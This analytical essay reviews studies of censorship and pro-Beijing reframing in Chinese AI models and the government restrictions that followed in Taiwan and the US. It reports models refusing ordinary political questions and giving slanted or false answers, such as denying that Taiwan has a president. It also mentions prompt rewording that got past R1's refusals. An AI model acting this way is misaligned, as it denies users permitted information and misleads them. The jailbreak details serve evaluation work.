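These results also count against Ko's theory about English. CAISI found much more of the party line in Chinese, Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese, and NewsGuard's failure rate was slightly higher in Mandarin. The difference in script may explain part of the disagreement. Ko used the traditional characters of Taiwan, while Pan and Xu used the simplified characters of the mainland, and a model may answer differently when the script suggests that the reader is Taiwanese.

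### Whether every model censors for its home audience

All these tests asked mainly about subjects on which Beijing has an official line. A defender of the Chinese companies could therefore argue that American models might look just as bad on subjects sensitive in America.

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They prompted 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel with "Tell me about" and the name of a public figure, in the six official languages of the United Nations. The 2,371 figures included politicians, activists and diplomats. Of the 156,486 answers, 3.3% were refusals.

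DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often when asked about people born in China, and two Russian models when asked about people born in Russia. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Noels and colleagues conclude that censorship occurs in models everywhere and mostly serves the developer's domestic audience.

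The evidence that models refuse most for a home audience is less consistent than that conclusion suggests. Only the Russian models clearly refused most in their own language, while DeepSeek and Qwen refused most in Arabic. Many models showed no pattern by country. Noels and colleagues use "censorship" for any refusal or notable omission, whether or not anyone intended it. Some refusals came from models that may have lacked information on the person in the question.

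They also looked for soft censorship, which they defined as leaving out a point of praise or blame that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but left out a good deal about them. Claude also had a high rate of omissions overall. Both tend to write short answers, which leave out more even without censorship. In the test of whether models mentioned crimes, enough models agreed on at least one point for only nine of the 57 Chinese figures, so the results for China are especially uncertain.

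Gemini, made by an American company, also withholds political information, and users who want to read about an American politician can fairly complain when it refuses to answer. Yuanbao went further when it denied that Taiwan has a president, because it gave users a government's claim in place of the missing information.

Some Chinese models also give China's official positions in reply to questions that have nothing to do with China. CEIAS found this when it asked about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched from the country in question to China's official positions in about one answer in three, and DeepSeek did so in about one in four.

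Western models also lean towards Beijing to some extent, particularly in Chinese. Fortune reports that in the study by Waight and colleagues, Claude Sonnet's Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English one 68.8% of the time. This compares Claude only with itself, so it does not show that Claude is as favourable as DeepSeek. Ko's scores suggest that Western models usually lean much less, though Grok 3 and Mistral Large 3 are exceptions.

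### Newer models and the shift from refusal to reframing

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a successor to R1 and V3.1, in April 2026. Moonshot followed K2 Thinking and K2.5 with Kimi K3 in July, and Alibaba has followed Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3 with Qwen3.5. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used newer American models for comparison, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 instead of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. Pan and Xu tested the oldest set, with seven of its nine models from 2023. None of CAISI's reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 repeats the test of CCP narratives.

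The best evidence on how the behaviour has changed comes from tests of models that describe pictures. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested seven Chinese models and two others with images on subjects such as Taiwan, Xinjiang and the 1989 protests. They counted refusals separately from reframing, in which an answer advances the Chinese government's narrative. For example, one model called the flag of the Republic of China "a flag of Taiwan Province". The AI models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 judged all 21,708 answers.

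The Chinese models reframed 12.9% of the time and the two others 4.0%, but with so few models in the second group, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence for an effect of language was stronger, since all nine models reframed more often in Chinese. The study also looked at four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen.

| Model | Reframed | Refused |
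|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.0% | 4.6% |

Yang and colleagues describe this as censorship moving from a visible form to an invisible one. Their data support a rise in reframing better than they support such a shift. Refusals fell by 4.4 percentage points while reframing rose by 28, so most of the newly slanted answers cannot have replaced refusals. Newer models may reframe more because they recognise more of the pictures. They also write about four times as much, which gives them more room to repeat an official claim. The four models differ in size and design, and they all come from one company.

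Some evidence from text models is similar. China Media Project (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered sensitive questions with political slogans more readily than earlier versions of R1, which had at least tried to match the depth of ChatGPT's answers. DeepSeek's newer V4 Flash still refuses to answer some questions, however.

If reframing is growing, tests that count only refusals will make newer models look better than they are. Qwen3.5 refuses less often than Qwen2-VL, but its answers follow the official line almost seven times as often. Keyword searches don't solve the problem, since the one Yang and colleagues tried found 73% of the refusals but less than 5% of the reframed answers.

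## Whether people and governments should avoid these models

The NSB's argument against downloading the five apps has four steps:

1. The apps collect more personal data than they need.
2. Chinese law can oblige the companies to hand that data to the authorities.
3. The chatbots' answers carry the positions of the Chinese state.
4. So the public should not download the apps.

The first two steps support the conclusion without the third, which belongs to a separate argument about content. That argument has a gap, because an answer that repeats the party line does little harm unless readers believe it or miss something they needed to know.

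Other Taiwanese officials went further than the NSB. The Mainland Affairs Council, which handles Taiwan's policy towards China, said on the same day that Beijing is using AI models and other apps to spread disinformation and divide Taiwanese society, the Taipei Times reported. Three days later President Lai Ching-te urged businesses as well as individuals to avoid Chinese apps with security problems. According to TVBS News' *Taiwan identifies Chinese AI cybersecurity threats* (2025), Lai warned that China might use AI models for hacking and for "cognitive warfare", or attempts to shape public opinion in Taiwan.

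### The data argument and its limits

Anyone who types a question into DeepSeek's app sends it to a company with servers in China. When the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, it warned that prompts from government staff "could produce actionable intelligence", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). DHS added that Chinese law gives the state's cyber and intelligence bodies extensive authority to enter private companies' systems. Both DHS and the NSB base their warnings on what the law and the apps make possible. Press accounts of those warnings mention no case in which Chinese officials read someone's chats.

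An army officer, a chip engineer or an activist with relatives in China has much more to lose from using these models than someone who wants a recipe. The NSB gave everyone the same advice, which is easier to follow than a rule about which messages are sensitive. But some people who follow it give up a useful product for a small gain in safety.

Chatbots from any country carry some of this risk. Taiwan already forbids officials to give confidential or personal information to any generative AI, including American products.

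The argument for avoiding these models because of data collection is weakest for open-weight models, since a downloaded copy can run without sending anything to the developer. The argument about slanted content still applies, because the downloaded model has the slant too.

| How someone uses the model | Does data reach the Chinese developer? | What happens to the slant |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | Yes | Stays, and the app may add a filter |
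| A copy hosted by a company outside China | Not directly | Stays |
| A copy on the user's own machine | No | Stays |
| A version that someone has retrained | Depends on who hosts it | Shrinks by an uncertain amount |

Two US House committees that investigated American companies' use of Chinese AI models are critical of the models, but said that hosting them on American servers makes it much less likely that user data goes straight to China, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

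Some security worries remain that have little to do with whether an app collects a user's location. DHS warned that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, and the committees concluded that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. These are reasons to test a model before giving it access to important systems.

### Whether slanted answers change beliefs

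In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model that favours a leader also agrees with false claims about that leader.

In March 2025 they asked DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral to rate six world leaders and several countries from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, especially in simplified Chinese. But it consistently rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi, and when asked in English about countries and regions, it gave its highest ratings to Taiwan and Japan. Taiwan's high rating is surprising because DeepSeek's chatbot denies that Taiwan is a country. A request for a rating may not trigger the stock reply that a question about Taiwan's status does.

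The researchers then told DeepSeek and GPT-4o how favourably to regard each leader and asked how far they agreed with false statements, such as that Vladimir Putin had knelt before Xi in Moscow. The more favourable the assigned attitude, the more the models agreed with flattering falsehoods. The assigned attitude had less effect on their agreement with hostile falsehoods, particularly for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek rejected the hostile claims about Xi whatever attitude it had been given. Chang and colleagues conclude that propaganda glorifying a leader gets past a model's safeguards more easily than propaganda attacking one.

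That conclusion may be right, but the experiment supports it only indirectly. The prompt told the models what attitude to take, so they may only have been role-playing. The result doesn't show that DeepSeek's own mild preference for Xi leads it to spread falsehoods.

More importantly for the NSB's argument, no human readers took part. Chang and colleagues wrote that existing research had not directly measured whether chatting with a language model increases belief in misinformation, and they recommended survey experiments to find out. They did cite research in which people regarded AI as more credible than humans, and a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with a chatbot durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories by up to 20%.

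A chatbot that can talk people out of false beliefs can presumably also persuade them of new ones. But the chatbot in that experiment argued at length against a theory that each person held, which is a much stronger intervention than a sentence about Taiwan's status in the middle of an answer about history.

The effect probably also depends on what the reader already knows. A Taiwanese adult who has voted for president and reads that Taiwan has no head of state is more likely to distrust the chatbot than to doubt the election. A student in another country with no view on the matter could easily accept the same answer, and a Taiwanese reader could easily accept what the chatbot says about a reef in the South China Sea. Omissions don't need to persuade anyone, because a teenager who asks about Tiananmen and gets no answer doesn't learn what happened. If this is right, Taiwan has more to fear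 from what foreigners read about it than from what its own citizens read, and advice to the Taiwanese public doesn't change what foreigners read.

The Mainland Affairs Council's claim is harder to support than the NSB's because it attributes a purpose to Beijing. China's content rules apply to services for the public inside China. A company that follows them at home may give the same answers abroad even if no one in Beijing considered Taiwanese users. Hung Pu-chao's version of the argument doesn't depend on intent. Hung told the Taipei Times that the real risk is "narrative infiltration", in which a technology looks neutral but produces political text guided by state ideology.

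Stock replies also seem unlikely to divide a society, since everyone gets the same one. The NSB's finding that the models readily write rumours and inflammatory text fits the council's claim better. But a propagandist in Beijing could generate such text and post it on Taiwanese social media even if nobody in Taiwan had downloaded the app.

### Japanese products built on Chinese models

People who avoid the five apps may still use the models, because companies outside China retrain open-weight models and release them under new names. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) found that six companies had released 19 such models in Japan by the end of July 2025, all built on Alibaba's Qwen or on DeepSeek. Developers liked Qwen because it handles Japanese well and its licence allows commercial use.

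Ito and Takaguchi tested four Japanese models based on Qwen to see whether the political training survived, along with 17 Chinese models and four versions of Meta's Llama. They used 300 questions about the overthrow of the government, national security and national unity, from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published to check compliance with China's safety rules. They counted answers containing a refusal, such as "I cannot answer", or a reservation, such as "As an AI language model".

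| Models | Refused or expressed a reservation |
|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models, average | 40.7% |
| Japanese model A | 0% |
| Japanese model B | 0% |
| Japanese model C | 11% |
| Japanese model D | 35.7% |
| 4 Llama models, average | 5.8% |

Model D was almost as restrictive as the average Chinese model. Model C, which a Japanese company had retrained for Japanese customers, refused less often. But when asked about support for divisive actions in Taiwan, it replied that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China and cited the Chinese constitution.

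The other two models never refused, and Ito and Takaguchi read the answers and confirmed that much of the political character had gone. All four models had received extra pretraining on Japanese text, so that alone doesn't explain the difference, and the researchers could not tell what does.

The percentages are an imperfect measure of bias toward Beijing. A cautious model from any country might refuse many of the questions, because they asked for help with something harmful, such as using false information to build support for Uyghur independence. One of the Llama models refused 21.3% of the time, more often than three of the four Japanese models. The test may also overstate how often Japanese customers see refusals, because it was in simplified Chinese, which few of them would use. But counting refusals misses answers that take Beijing's side.

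The study shows that a Chinese model's political training sometimes survives in another company's product, and buyers can't tell from the product's name whether it has. Some of the 19 models were registered as "domestic base models" in projects run by Japan's economy ministry and a national research agency. Ito and Takaguchi urge caution with that label but do not call for companies to stop building on Chinese models.

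### The case for using them anyway

Ko, the Taiwanese legislator whose benchmark all six Chinese models failed, also opposes a general boycott. Ko writes that the aim should be "informed deployment with appropriate safeguards, not categorical avoidance". Chinese models may understand the Chinese language and Chinese-speaking cultures better than Western ones, and their cloud services often cost less. Ko also mentions research in which Chinese models, particularly Qwen2-VL, did better than Western models on questions about pictures of daily life in Taiwan, though a model with such knowledge can evidently still call Taiwan a province.

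Ko suggests that users check answers by making the model reason through several perspectives, or choose an "unlocked" version with fewer restrictions, such as the DeepSeek model that the American search company Perplexity has offered. For organisations with strict requirements on Taiwan's sovereignty, Ko recommends running a model locally and testing it independently.

This advice suits a company with engineers better than a person using a chatbot app. Checking an answer from several perspectives also helps most when the user already suspects a problem, and soft censorship gives little cause for suspicion. Unlocking works well on refusals. Naseh and colleagues got past most of R1's by changing the prompt, but a slant in the training text could remain. Ko and the NSB disagree less than they seem to, because Ko mainly addresses organisations that deploy models and the NSB was warning people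 about apps.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees, both critics of these models, published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The report found that companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American models, and that no American open-weight model could compete on both price and performance.

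The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American companies use the models.

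The chairs' main argument against this is dependence. They compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing Chinese models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions.

The comparison is only partly convincing. Prokerala reports that DoorDash expected to need about six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system. That is a serious delay for a business, but replacing a model is still far easier than replacing Huawei equipment, which requires work on phone masts. The chairs are more convincing when they say that much of the use is hard to track, because a company can't replace a model it doesn't know it has.

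The investigation was also about content. The Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* quotes the chairs' complaint to Airbnb that Chinese models "manipulate what they say". This seems a minor risk for a customer-service assistant, since few guests ask about Tiananmen. It would matter more in a school, a newsroom or a product that summarises the news.

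### What governments have restricted

Taiwan restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, months before the NSB's inspection. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk* gives possible data leaks and cross-border transfers as the reason, and doesn't mention the chatbot's political answers. The ministry relied on 2019 principles that restrict products that endanger national cybersecurity. The principles cover central and local government, public schools, state-owned enterprises and public venues, including those run by contractors. Regulators must also make sure that critical infrastructure operators comply.

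The rules for the other four apps are less clear. The ministry's notice names only DeepSeek, so an official could have read it as not covering Doubao or Tongyi. But after the NSB's announcement, the deputy digital minister, Isabel Hou, told legislators that all government agencies were prohibited from using Chinese AI applications, the Taipei Times reported. Her reported remarks do not mention a separate order for the other four. The notice and her statement are consistent if the 2019 principles already covered those apps. The ministry classed DeepSeek as a risk largely because it is a Chinese product that might send data abroad, and the same reasoning applies to all five.

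None of this stops private citizens from using the apps. When a legislator asked Hou whether Taiwan would ban Chinese generative AI more widely, as some countries have done, Hou called it "an option to be considered within the scope of legal authority".

The United States has taken a similar approach. A Department of Homeland Security order, dated 24 July 2026 and published on 20 October, bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they have, unless they obtain an exception. It does not apply to private businesses or individuals, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025, also because of concerns about data.

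The American order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek's technology. The data argument can't justify extending the ban this far, because a product that runs entirely on American servers need not send prompts to China. DHS's warning about malware and vulnerabilities could justify it. According to Bot Mutiny, the risks DHS lists do not include propaganda or censorship.

The order binds only agencies, but experts in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expected it to influence which models private software firms and cloud providers choose.

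### Beijing's response

China's government responded to the American order the day it was published. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicizing technology and trade. The commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" if it caused substantive harm to China's interests. Zhang (2026) reported both statements in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, published by the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper.

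Neither statement addresses whether Chinese authorities can obtain users' data, which was the main reason for the order. China's own rules on generative AI also weaken the complaint about discrimination. As Ito and Takaguchi point out, the rules apply to foreign companies that offer services to the public in China, so an American chatbot there would also have to uphold "core socialist values". Beijing has a better case against the ban on third-party products, where the risk to data is smaller.

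The Global Times also quoted Chinese analysts who argued that American agencies would pay more for AI and that the order could not stop the spread of models anyone can download. Some evidence supports them. Zhang cites CNBC figures showing that Chinese models have accounted for more than 30% of American companies' usage on OpenRouter, the service Ko used, every week since 8 February 2026, and for as much as 46%. OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around for cheap models, so the share among all American companies is probably lower.

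### Taiwan's own models

Taiwan is also trying to give its people an alternative. In July 2026 Taiwan's Central News Agency, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that Taiwan was speeding up work on its own generative AI models. The models are meant to counter the large amount of Chinese content in other models' training data and to protect Taiwan's language and culture.

Using a local developer doesn't by itself solve the problem. Academia Sinica's test model was Taiwanese, but its Chinese training data still caused a dispute. Adapting Qwen, as Japanese developers have, would carry the risk that Ito and Takaguchi found. An American model such as Llama isn't subject to China's rules on refusals, but it too may have learned the Communist Party's phrases from the Chinese web.

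Taiwanese developers most need text from Taiwan, but there isn't much of it. China has about 60 times as many people, and Ko argues that Taiwan's copyright law makes the shortage worse. The law carries criminal penalties, and its broad definition of reproduction may cover AI training, so developers who train on Taiwanese books or articles without permission could risk prosecution. Ko proposes a fair-use exemption for AI training or a system of collective licences. Either would let developers use more of what Taiwanese people have written about their own country.
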